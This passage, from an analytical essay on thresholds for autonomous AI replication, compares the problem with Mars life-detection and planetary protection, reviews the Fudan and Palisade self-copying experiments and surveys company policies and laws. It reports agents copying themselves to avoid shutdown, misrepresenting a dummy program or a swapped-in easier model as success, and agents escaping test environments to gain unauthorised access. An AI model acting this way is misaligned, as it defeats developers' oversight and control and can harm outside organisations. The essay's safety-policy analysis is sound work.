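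The evidence for assembly theory's cut-off has the same weakness. Marshall and colleagues describe about ten kinds of lifeless sample, none of which scored above 15. Even if these had been chosen at random from all lifeless chemistry, a quarter of that chemistry could still score higher. The argument for 15 therefore relies heavily on the simulation.

Developers should compare the cut-off with the top of the plausible range for a system's success rate, because comparing it with the best estimate rewards them for testing very little. Suppose a developer promises to act if the success rate reaches 20 per cent. If the system fails all ten test runs, the best estimate is zero, but the true rate could be 26 per cent, so the developer must either act or do more runs. After 30 failures in 30 runs, the highest plausible rate is 10 per cent, and the developer can release the system.

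### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

How cautious to be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* now be the probability that a system is capable of dangerous replication. Releasing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed danger. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. The two are equal when

*p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger).

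If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of danger reaches 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 per cent. If it is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent.

The 1 per cent cut-off applies to the probability that the system is dangerous, not to its pass rate. In the earlier illustration, a system that failed a necessary task had a 0.7 per cent chance of being capable of ARA, which would be low enough for release, while one that failed a borderline task had a 5 per cent chance, which would be too high.

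Nobody knows the true ratio of the harm from a missed danger to the harm from a false alarm. The developer is poorly suited to choose it, because other people would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. If the developer counted only a tenth of that harm, the ratio would fall from 99 to 9.9, and it would wait until the probability of danger reached about 9 per cent. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to set the ratio.

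The rule also assumes that acting prevents the harm, and it treats each decision separately. A developer that released 20 systems, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, would have an 18 per cent chance of releasing at least one dangerous system. COSPAR's general guideline instead says that the chance of contaminating a planetary body over a whole period of exploration should be no more than one in 1,000.

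### Leaving room for the next model

COSPAR's margins mainly have to cover what biologists don't yet know, because microbes on Earth won't evolve to grow at much lower temperatures by next year. A margin for AI has to cover both what evaluators don't yet know and what will change before the next round of tests. Users may build a better scaffold for a model after its release, and a new version may arrive before the developer has finished strengthening its security.

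Success rates can rise sharply from one model to the next. In Palisade's tests of installing another model, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a running copy in 16 per cent of runs and Opus 4.6 in 81 per cent. Subtracting that 65-point jump from a feared level of 50 per cent gives a negative number, so it is better to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds rose from 0.19 to 4.3, or about 22-fold. A success rate of 50 per cent means odds of 1, so a system one 22-fold jump below that level has odds of 1/22, or a success rate of about 4 per cent.

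On that reasoning, a developer that fears a success rate of 50 per cent should start acting at 4 per cent, and evaluators would need about 70 runs without a success to show that a system was below that rate. One pair of models is a poor basis for a general rule, and this jump may have been unusually large. If the odds typically rise fivefold between tests, the cut-off would be about 17 per cent. Testing more often also allows a smaller margin, because less can change between tests.

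A cut-off can also be too low. The places on Mars where microbes from Earth might grow, called special regions, are also among those where Martian life might survive, so planetary scientists have argued for years about whether the limits on contamination there are too strict. An ordinary lander may carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, but one that lands in a special region may carry only 30. *Habitability on Early Mars and the Search for Biosignatures with the ExoMars Rover* explains that the ExoMars rover can't enter these regions because engineers would have to sterilise the whole lander and rover, as they did for Viking. The paper accepts the restriction because the rover is looking for ancient life. *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late* calls it paradoxical that missions equipped to find life avoid the special regions.

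*Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?* adds that nobody has confirmed that any special region exists, so it is unclear what the policy is protecting. This is a weak objection, because a precaution has to apply before anyone is sure. A stronger objection is that if scientists keep avoiding the most promising places, they may fail to find the life that the policy exists to help them study.

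An AI threshold that is too low would keep useful systems from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. If every new model exceeded the threshold, the result would also no longer help distinguish between models, and the developer would have an excuse to rewrite the threshold. COSPAR similarly warns that a false positive in a returned sample could lead to needlessly strict rules for all later missions.

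Some false alarms are unavoidable. If a developer acts at a probability of 1 per cent, about 99 of every 100 systems right at the cut-off will be harmless, and critics will be able to cite many false alarms. This is another reason to start with less disruptive responses, such as guarding the weights more closely, and to save the most disruptive restrictions for a higher probability, provided the earlier measures reduce the danger in the meantime.

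## Judging a claim that the threshold has been crossed

A developer can choose a cut-off before testing, get a result that exceeds it, and still not know whether to believe the result. NASA's Viking scientists faced this problem in 1976. They had agreed beforehand what would count as a sign of life on Mars, and an experiment on each lander found it, but most of them concluded that they had not detected life.

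### The Labeled Release experiment

Each lander carried three biology experiments. Gilbert Levin designed the one called Labeled Release, which worked like this:

1. The lander sealed some soil in a chamber and added a little water containing seven nutrients made with radioactive carbon.
2. A detector measured radioactivity in the air above the soil. Microbes that digested the nutrients would give off radioactive gas.
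3. If gas appeared, the lander heated another portion of soil to 160°C for three hours, which should kill any microbes, and repeated the test.

A reactive chemical in the soil could also break down the nutrients and release such gas, so *Clays and the Origin of Life* goes too far in describing the gas as proof of microbes. The heated sample was meant to distinguish the two explanations, but it could do so only if the chemical survived the heat.

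Accounts differ on what the Viking scientists had agreed a positive result would mean. According to *Vikings search for life on Mars*, a positive result from any one of the three experiments would mean that they had found life. In a teaching case from NSTA, the American science teachers' association, one positive result would only be evidence for life. The difference began to matter when a positive result arrived. Harold Klein, who led the biology team, called a false positive "extremely unlikely" around the time of the first landing, in a summary that Time later quoted.

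The first data came in on the evening of 30 July. Patricia Straat, Levin's co-experimenter, printed them out and said, "Oh my God, it's positive." She told Scientific American that most of the team did not think they had found life, and that she and Levin weren't convinced either. The experiment went on to give four positive results at two sites about 6,400 kilometres apart. The results were roughly what one would expect from microbes, since soil heated to 160°C gave off no radioactive gas and soil heated to only 50°C gave off much less than untreated soil.

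Other results looked more like chemistry. In the Gas Exchange experiment, soil released a burst of oxygen on contact with water. *What Is Life—and How Do We Search for It in Other Worlds?* considers a biological cause unlikely because the reaction was very fast and still happened after heating. In the Labeled Release experiment, a second dose of nutrients produced no lasting new release of gas. Microbes in Earth soil would normally have digested the second dose too, whereas a chemical might have run out during the first. Yet *Vikings search for life on Mars* treats a fresh surge of gas as the result that would have pointed to chemistry. A follow-up test is much less useful if people disagree about what each outcome would mean.

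### The missing organic molecules

The strongest argument against life came from an instrument outside the biology package, which heated soil and identified the gases released. It could detect organic molecules at a few parts per billion, but it found only two simple chlorine compounds, which the scientists attributed to cleaning fluid. *On Mars* (Ezell and Ezell, 1984), NASA's history of the programme, records the team's reactions. Gerald Soffen, the project scientist, could not accept a positive biology result as life without organic molecules. Klein thought their absence made life "much less attractive" as an explanation but did not rule it out. He pointed out that a steak ends up much the same whether an animal digests it or someone puts it in acid.

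Vance Oyama, who devised the Gas Exchange experiment, proposed a chemical explanation in which sunlight produced peroxides in the Martian atmosphere and soil, and these peroxides broke down the nutrients.

The negative result later proved weaker than it had seemed. Cleland and Chyba reported that the instrument could have missed a million cells per gram. Then in 2008 another lander found perchlorate on Mars, a chemical that destroys organic molecules when heated with them. Researchers added perchlorate to desert soil from Chile, heated it as Viking had done, and got the same two chlorine compounds that Viking had detected. Viking's compounds could therefore have been the remains of Martian organic matter. Scientists hoped the mix of chlorine isotopes would show whether the chlorine came from Earth, but a 2021 measurement found that the mix on Mars is almost the same as on Earth.

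Benner said in WHYY's *The redemption of Viking* that the balance of evidence now favours Levin. That goes too far, because perchlorate supports arguments on both sides. It explains how the instrument could have missed organic molecules, but radiation also turns it into hypochlorite, which reacts with amino acids. In 2013 the astrobiologist Richard Quinn used that reaction to produce results like those of the Labeled Release experiment. Neither explanation has prevailed, although *Life on Venus?*, a 2025 review, notes that the scientific community has still not accepted the result as a detection of life.

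### Levin's dissent

Levin defended the result until his death in 2021. In *The Viking Labeled Release Experiment and Life on Mars* he wrote that it had met all the criteria set before the mission. He gave his fullest popular account in *I'm Convinced We Found Evidence of Life on Mars in the 1970s*, published in Scientific American in 2019. According to that article, his team had run the experiment several thousand times on soils and microbial cultures from Earth without one false result. He added that soil from under a Martian rock reacted as strongly as soil from the open surface, which counted against the idea that ultraviolet light had made the reactive chemical in place, and that nobody had found a definitive chemical explanation.

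The thousands of tests showed that the experiment worked on Earth, but they couldn't show how often Martian chemistry would imitate life. Only a lifeless sample can give a false positive, and none of the samples was Martian soil. Klein, in *Did Viking Discover Life on Mars?* (1999), rejected the comparison with microbes on Earth as implausible. Levin weakened his case by adding poor evidence, including a wormlike shape in a photograph and moving lights on the Martian surface.

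His proposal for a new experiment was much better. Many organic molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things generally use only one. Both forms react alike in ordinary chemistry. A lander could feed the soil each form separately and compare the gas released, and everyone would know beforehand which result favoured which explanation.

### Whether the goalposts moved

The scientists did change the rule after seeing the result. The team had agreed before launch that one positive experiment was enough, but once they had one, they also wanted organic molecules. Soffen had fought for the organics instrument throughout the project, so he at least hadn't invented this requirement to avoid an awkward answer.

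The team was right not to announce life, even though the result met its rule for doing so. The rule assumed that a false positive was very unlikely, but the burst of oxygen in the Gas Exchange experiment suggested that Martian soil contained reactive chemicals unlike those in the test soils. That gave the team much less reason to trust a single positive result.

Their use of the organics result is harder to defend. Many of them took it as enough to reject the claim of life without establishing that the instrument could detect as few microbes as the Labeled Release experiment could. If Levin was right about his experiment's sensitivity, soil with 100,000 cells per gram could have given a positive result in the Labeled Release experiment and a negative result in the organics instrument, with both working properly.

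A disputed positive result should also lead to a better test. Levin complained in 2019 that no NASA lander had carried a life-detection experiment to Mars in the 43 years since Viking. Horowitz, another member of the biology team, told people who would never give up on Martian life that nobody could prove the rocks in Viking's photographs weren't living things that looked like rocks. His point was fair, but a specific new test would have answered Levin's claim of a positive result far better.

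### The Confidence of Life Detection scale

Astrobiologists have since tried to separate finding a promising signal from concluding that it came from life. In 2021, James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and his colleagues proposed the seven-level Confidence of Life Detection scale. Most of its levels have a fairly natural counterpart for AI.

| Level | Evidence for life | Evidence for AI replication |
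|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists detect a signal that life is known to produce | A new copy is running |
| 2 | They rule out contamination | Nobody helped, and the copy is real |
| 3 | They show that life could produce the signal in that environment | The system could do the same outside the laboratory |
| 4 | They show that all known non-biological sources are implausible there | The prepared surroundings don't explain the success |
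| 5 | They find a second, independent signal of life | A different kind of test gives the same answer |
| 6 | New observations rule out alternatives that others proposed after the announcement | New runs answer the critics' objections |
| 7 | Independent observers find behaviour that the theory of life there predicts | Other evaluators correctly predict what the system can do in new conditions |

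On this scale, the Labeled Release result passes the first two levels and arguably the third, but it fails the fourth because peroxides or hypochlorite could have produced it without life. With the scale, the team could have reported a level in 1976 instead of choosing between "life" and "no life".

In 2022, a community workshop's report on standards of evidence turned much the same concerns into questions. Researchers should ask whether the signal is real, whether they have identified it correctly, whether something non-living could produce it, whether life would be likely to produce it in that place, and whether independent evidence agrees. One advantage over the scale is that researchers can answer these questions in any order. A team might have excellent evidence on the fourth question and very little on the second, which a single number would not show.

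### Explanations nobody has thought of

Level 4 covers only the non-biological explanations that scientists already know. Nobody on the Viking team knew about perchlorate in the soil, so even a careful list of alternatives made in 1976 would have left it out. The philosopher Peter Vickers and his colleagues called this the problem of unconceived alternatives in a 2023 paper on the scale. They argued that the possible non-biological causes of most signals are rather poorly explored, so scientists can't put a reliable number on their confidence that a signal came from life. They recommended following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports how much evidence there is and how far experts agree, then describes its confidence in words.

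The problem is smaller for AI in one respect, because evaluators build the test environment and can read a record of every command the agent gave. No one has such a record of what happened in Martian mud. But evaluators can still overlook a leftover password or a half-finished installation that leaves the agent much less to do, or an almost identical task in the model's training. The best protection is to let people who would like the claim to be false examine the environment before the test, while they can still get it changed.

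### A Martian rock and a distant planet

In September 2025, scientists working with NASA's Perseverance rover reported a potential sign of ancient life in a Martian mudstone. The rock had small spots containing an iron phosphate and an iron sulphide, close to organic matter. Microbes in mud on Earth often leave these minerals behind as they feed. Non-biological reactions can also make them, but the best-known ones need heat, and the rock showed no sign of having been heated.

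NASA called the finding "the closest we have ever come to discovering life on Mars". It clears the first level of the scale, and contamination is unlikely to explain minerals embedded in a rock. The ancient lakebed also seems a reasonable place for such microbes. The claim stops at the fourth level because low-temperature chemistry might still explain the spots. The rover's sample is still on Mars, so the laboratories that could do most to settle the question cannot test it. In 2026, WHYY still described the finding as a potential biosignature.

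The claim about K2-18b, a planet 124 light-years away, is much weaker. In April 2025 a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at Cambridge reported signs of dimethyl sulphide, or a closely related gas, in its atmosphere. Marine microbes make most of the dimethyl sulphide on Earth. The team put the chance that the signal was a statistical fluke at 0.3 per cent. Other groups reanalysed the data that year and found that different gases, or no distinctive gas at all, fitted about as well. Scientists have also found dimethyl sulphide on a comet, so even a confirmed detection on K2-18b wouldn't prove much.

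The Martian minerals are certainly there, but people disagree about what made them. On K2-18b, people disagree about whether the gas is there at all, so the claim hasn't securely reached the first level. The figure of 0.3 per cent leaves out the other explanations, so it doesn't mean that there is a 99.7 per cent chance of life, or even of dimethyl sulphide.

### The Fudan studies

The best-known claim that AI has crossed a replication threshold came from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested two open-weight models, and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 32.

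| | December 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B | 32 models with 1.67 to 123 billion parameters |
| Runs per model | 10 | 10 |
| Task | Start a copy on the same machine | Log in to a service, obtain a second environment and start a copy there |
| Result | 5 and 9 successes in 10 | 11 models succeeded at least once |

In both studies the researchers gave a scaffold one short instruction and then did not intervene. A run in the second study counted as a success if the copied model and its scaffold were both running and the copy answered a greeting. The two best models that Pan and colleagues name succeeded in 70 per cent of runs, and Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30 per cent. Only models that scored above 39 on a general test of ability succeeded. The paper reports 11 successful systems in the abstract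 and results but nine elsewhere.

The failures also show that these systems could handle many of the steps but had an unreliable understanding of what they were copying. In the first study, Llama3.1 sometimes overlooked its copy's need for a running model. In some of these runs it started a dummy program and presented it as the copy's "brain". Another agent shut down its own model in response to a suspected conflict between two programs.

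Counting models that succeed "at least once" in ten runs has the same limits as RepliBench's pass@10 scores. With a hundred runs each, more of the 32 models might have succeeded. The 21 failures are therefore weak evidence that those models lack the ability, and the 11 successes are little evidence of reliability.

### What the set-up supplied

Critics objected that the agents were only copying a program that already worked and fixing a few problems along the way. In the second study, the researchers included the login details in the instruction, and the service provided an environment with a powerful graphics processor. The agent's own folder contained the weights, its scaffold code and ready-made programs for starting both. The paper describes how a human would carry out the whole procedure in five steps, so a short fixed script could have done it every time.

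But the agents didn't have those five steps, so they had to work out what they were made of and what the copy needed. The researchers had also deliberately left some required software off the list. Llama3.3-70B overcame about 90 per cent of the obstacles it met. Overcoming them is better evidence than the final copy, because a fixed script would have produced the copy without solving any problems.

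Pan and colleagues treat obtaining resources as a separate ability, and add that people increasingly give agents access to other machines. This reasonably defends the experiment, but not the claim about a red line. They also report successful runs under harsher conditions, in which the second environment lacked software or disk space. These runs are signs of adaptation, though the paper gives no success rates for the harsher conditions.

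The most alarming scenario is the least convincing. An agent copied itself without an instruction to replicate, after reading a notice that its version would be shut down because of "self-replication risk". The researchers had also told it to try to keep the system running. The agent had therefore been given both the idea of copying itself and a reason to do it. One such run is very weak evidence of how often an agent would do this by itself.

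### The contrast with developers' assessments

Fudan University's project website, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, contrasts these results with reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini had not passed the company's main replication tasks, and Google's Gemini 1.0 models had completed none of the relevant tasks. Pan and colleagues concluded that the developers had failed to bring out what their models could do. They complained, fairly, that the companies had not published enough about their scaffolds for anyone to check.

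But the tests differed. Google's involved a commercial cloud service, and one of OpenAI's involved payments in Bitcoin. Most of these tests asked a model to install somebody else's model, and OpenAI found apparent passes in which the agent had used an easier model than the task specified without disclosing it. The Fudan agents had access to their own files, including starting programs. A weaker model may well succeed at the Fudan task while a stronger one fails at OpenAI's, and both results can be correct.

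The website also describes a "novel" technique for bringing out abilities, using a scaffold optimised for the purpose, while the second paper calls the same scaffold generic. If a few extra planning steps explain why the Fudan results differ from the developers', that would be an important criticism of the developers' tests. Running the developers' tasks with the Fudan scaffold, and the Fudan task with the developers' scaffolds, would test this.

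Uuk and colleagues judged replication "speculative" overall but graded the second Fudan study, taken alone, "weakly plausible". These grades describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities. Under their rules, "speculative" can mean either that decent studies conflict, as they do here, or that every study has a serious flaw, so anyone using the grades should also read the reasons for them.

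Whether the systems crossed a red line depends on which line is meant. The website quotes a statement by prominent scientists, which rules out any AI that can make copies of itself or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This wording supports either answer, although the head of a French AI safety centre called it one of the few red lines that was "relatively clear". In the Fudan tests, people ordered the copying and supplied the second environment, so one could argue that the agents had both approval and assistance and did not cross the line. One could equally argue that they did, because they carried out the copying themselves and were plainly able to.

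The systems met much of ARA's replication condition and showed some adaptation, but nobody tested the remaining condition, whether they could support themselves. The claim reaches level 2 on the adapted scale, since the copies were real and no person helped during a run, but it falls short of level 3. Palisade's later experiments supplied independent evidence that models can copy themselves to other machines, though those experiments face their own objections about planted weaknesses.

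### How far one positive result should move anyone

Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system can replicate under realistic conditions. They run a test that 90 per cent of capable systems would pass, and the system passes. What they should now believe depends on how many incapable systems would pass as well. If the figure is 20 per cent, Bayes' rule gives

0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 33 per cent.

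| Incapable systems that pass | Chance of capability after a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 17% |

Much of the dispute over the Fudan studies is about which row applies. The runs are strong evidence that a model can copy itself into an environment someone has prepared for it. The researchers checked that the copies worked, so false positives should be rare. But the runs are weak evidence that a model could replicate in the wild, because many systems that couldn't do so would pass a test that didn't require them to earn money or find a machine.

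Evaluators seldom know the false-positive rate, and their uncertainty about it has a surprising effect. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be 5 or 50 per cent. It is tempting to average 67 and 17 and get 42 per cent. The right answer is lower. The average false-positive rate is 27.5 per cent, which gives

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.90 × 0.275) = 27 per cent.

A pass is more likely if the test is easy to pass by mistake, so a pass is some evidence that the test is poor. The Viking team reasoned in much this way when a positive result made them doubt the experiment. This reasoning is sound as long as people also look for the fault they suspect.

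More evidence helps most when its possible errors have different causes from those in the existing evidence. If the false-positive rate is 20 per cent, passing a second test with the same error rates but independent errors would raise the probability that the claim is true from 33 to 69 per cent. Ten more runs in the same prepared environment would add much less.

### Grades of confidence and yes-or-no triggers

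A graded scale lets people report a result accurately before they agree on what it means, and it shows which evidence is missing. But no grade obliges anyone to act, so a developer who doesn't want to can always ask for one more alternative explanation to be ruled out. A yes-or-no trigger prevents that kind of delay, but Viking's trigger failed as soon as the people who had agreed to it stopped trusting the test.

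The two work better together if a developer ties its staged responses to levels of the scale. A working copy in a prepared environment (level 2) could be enough to require tighter security for the weights and a harder test by outside evaluators. Stronger restrictions could follow at level 3 or 4. Level 6 is too late for a first response because critics need time to think of objections and evaluators need time to answer them before a system can reach that level.

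A developer should also write down in advance which later test results could cancel a trigger, and how sensitive those tests must be. If the Viking team had agreed before launch that a failure to find organic molecules would override a positive result from the biology experiments, it would have had a reason to ask how many microbes the organics instrument could miss.

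## Writing the threshold into company policy and law

A developer with a definition, a set of tests and a cut-off still has to write them into a document that commits someone to act. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had policies that named replication. All three have since demoted or removed it, and each now focuses more on AI that speeds up AI research. The laws passed in the meantime mostly let the companies choose the threshold.

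### Red lines that depend on permission

Twenty-four experts signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing in March 2024, at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The newsletter AI Safety in China lists the statement's five red lines as autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Under the replication clause, which Fudan University's website quotes, no AI should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* adds that the clause isn't limited to exact copies.

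The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. It was launched at the United Nations in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent figures have signed it. The call doesn't mention replication, but its organisers give a ban on systems that can replicate "without explicit human authorization" as an example of a possible line. They say they don't endorse any particular line.

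The two wordings differ more than they seem to. The Beijing signatories may have meant that copying needs both approval and assistance, or that either one is enough. The Global Call's example doesn't mention assistance.

| How the copying happens | Beijing, strict reading | Beijing, loose reading | Global Call example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person orders it and helps | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
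| A person orders it and the system does the rest | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Nobody orders it, but someone unwittingly helps | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Nobody orders it or helps | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Nearly all the replication experiments so far belong in the second row, which is why people could disagree about whether the Fudan systems had crossed a red line.

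Both wordings also treat permission as if it were part of an ability. A system that can copy itself when told to can usually do so without being told, unless something outside the model prevents it, such as a password that only a person holds. Read literally, both texts therefore forbid any system that can copy itself unaided. If the drafters meant only to require a password, open-weight models are a problem, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the password.

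The World Economic Forum (2025) avoids this difficulty by listing "unauthorized self-replication" as something AI systems must not do, rather than something they must not be able to do. Whether a system has replicated is easier to judge than whether it could, but only after it has happened.

All of these are list definitions. They name a feature without giving a test for it or a theory of why it matters. None of them has any effect until a government or company adopts it.

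### Anthropic's threshold becomes a checkpoint

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company's ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections against theft and misuse, for any model with some of the abilities that lead up to autonomous replication. Anthropic defined those abilities operationally, by measuring them with a set of tasks. A later evaluation report set the warning line at passing half of five tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts.

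That threshold was more cautious than "half" suggests. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt would have a 65 per cent chance of passing a given task (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and about a 77 per cent chance of passing at least three of the five.

In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, the company would evaluate the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but it no longer had to put them in place automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and later decided that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, didn't require ASL-3.

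This reason is believable, since a model that manages some of the steps may be a long way from sustaining a population of copies. But it supports raising the threshold to full replication, whereas Anthropic removed the automatic consequence. In the same revision, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and asked its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer, on the grounds that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how big a buffer should be.

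Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has no replication threshold or checkpoint. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. Another covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and skill at deception to commit sabotage, for instance by interfering with the training of their successors. A population of AI copies on stolen machines might not meet that description, because nobody would be relying on it.

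The remaining threshold covers automated research, which for now Anthropic applies to AI research. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the speed, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

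This is the nearest thing in any company's policy to a theory-based definition. The theory is that AI that improves AI research will produce better AI, which will improve the research further. In July, Anthropic used the theory to decide a hard case. The threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down equally, because there would be no strong reason to expect progress to accelerate. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define in measurable terms, and has revised it several times.

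On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the decision on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the policy attaches some duties, including outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, to models that cross the threshold. On a literal reading, the company could meet the threshold without any released model triggering those duties. Anyone drafting a replication threshold that mentions "expected" abilities would need to specify whether the company or a particular model has to meet it.

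### What Anthropic's thresholds now trigger

The consequences of crossing a threshold changed as much as the thresholds did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

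In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a rewritten policy that separates what it will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic keeps some promises that depend on competitors. For example, it will delay development as needed if it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the research threshold but can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

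The argument has some force, but every developer can make it about the others, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes hasn't arisen yet.

### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and promised a scorecard for several tracked categories of risk. One was model autonomy, whose upper levels included surviving and replicating "in the wild". OpenAI had said it wouldn't release any model above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025), so it would not have released a system that could replicate in the wild.

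In April 2025, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* and moved autonomous replication and adaptation to a new group called Research Categories, for capabilities that could cause severe harm but didn't yet meet its criteria for tracking. It kept three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI studies the capabilities in the research group further, but no level of them triggers safeguards.

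The Decoder reports that OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring all five makes it easy to leave out a capability that qualifies. If OpenAI judged each criterion correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would track a capability that met all five only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). The "measurable" criterion also lets a company keep a danger off the list by not building a good test for it. The lack of good replication tests was a fair reason not to track replication yet in early 2025, but it is a much weaker reason now that AISI, Palisade and Anthropic's researchers have published some.

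Fortune found experts who praised the revision for putting more emphasis on autonomous replication, even though OpenAI had stopped tracking that ability. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought it hopeless to defend only against dangers we can describe in detail, especially with autonomous replication. He has a point, since people are unlikely to know in advance exactly how a replicator would do harm. But if a threshold doesn't describe the harm, evaluators have little idea what to test.

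OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. It sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers, most of which the company calls exploratory. At the top tier, a model outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, can hide from monitoring, and can gain resources and expand its capacity against active resistance. This description covers resource acquisition and adaptation but doesn't mention copying. It also describes a far more capable system than replication requires, since some small models can already copy themselves.

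OpenAI is more cautious in how it judges evidence than in how it defines its thresholds. It has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had, which is the right default for a dangerous capability.

### Google DeepMind and rented hardware

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, came closest to describing ARA. One of its critical levels covered a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on hardware it rented. This would have excluded a system that spread through household devices, because it would not have rented them.

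In the second version, released in February 2025, Google replaced that level with levels of "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model's ability to understand its situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. Google presented these as a way to deal with deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Unlike the old level, which was a short list of abilities, the new ones rest on a theory about how a model might get out of control. They don't cover what it would do afterwards.

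### What the laws require

The introductory recitals of the European Union's AI Act mention models that copy themselves as one possible source of risk. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show compliance with the Act, also lists self-replication among the possible causes of a loss of control. OpenAI's framework has a very similar passage that mentions self-improvement twice but never self-replication. Under the code, companies assess replication but define their own tiers of risk.

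California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk by outcome and doesn't mention replication. The outcome is a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework with thresholds they choose, and follow it.

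So in both places the law requires a company to have thresholds but does not set their levels. GovAI observes that company frameworks were a foundation for these laws. When a company drops a replication threshold, the law has none to replace it.

Both laws do use a precise number to decide which models they cover. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across three continents in Palisade's experiment, would therefore need about

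10²⁶ / (6 × 27 billion) = 617 trillion tokens

of training to come under the Californian law, and 62 trillion to meet the European presumption. Developers of models like this have typically reported using tens of trillions. The model with the best record of replication is therefore probably outside SB 53, and may be outside the European rules too unless the Commission designates it.

| Text | Place of replication | What meeting the wording triggers | Kind of definition |
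|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Red line | Nothing until somebody adopts it | List |
| Global Call, 2025 | Example of a red line | Nothing until somebody adopts it | List |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Threshold | Stronger safeguards | Operational |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Checkpoint | More tests and faster preparation | Operational |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Absent | Nothing specific to replication | Theory-based, for AI research |
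| OpenAI, 2023 | Part of a tracked category | No release above "medium" risk | List |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Matter for research | Further study | None yet |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Critical level | A response plan | List |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Absent | Nothing specific to replication | Theory-based, for undermining control |
| EU code of practice | Source of risk | A risk assessment | List |
| SB 53 | Absent | Duties set by the company's own framework | List of outcomes |

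### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents. Euronews reported in October that the EU was investigating (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

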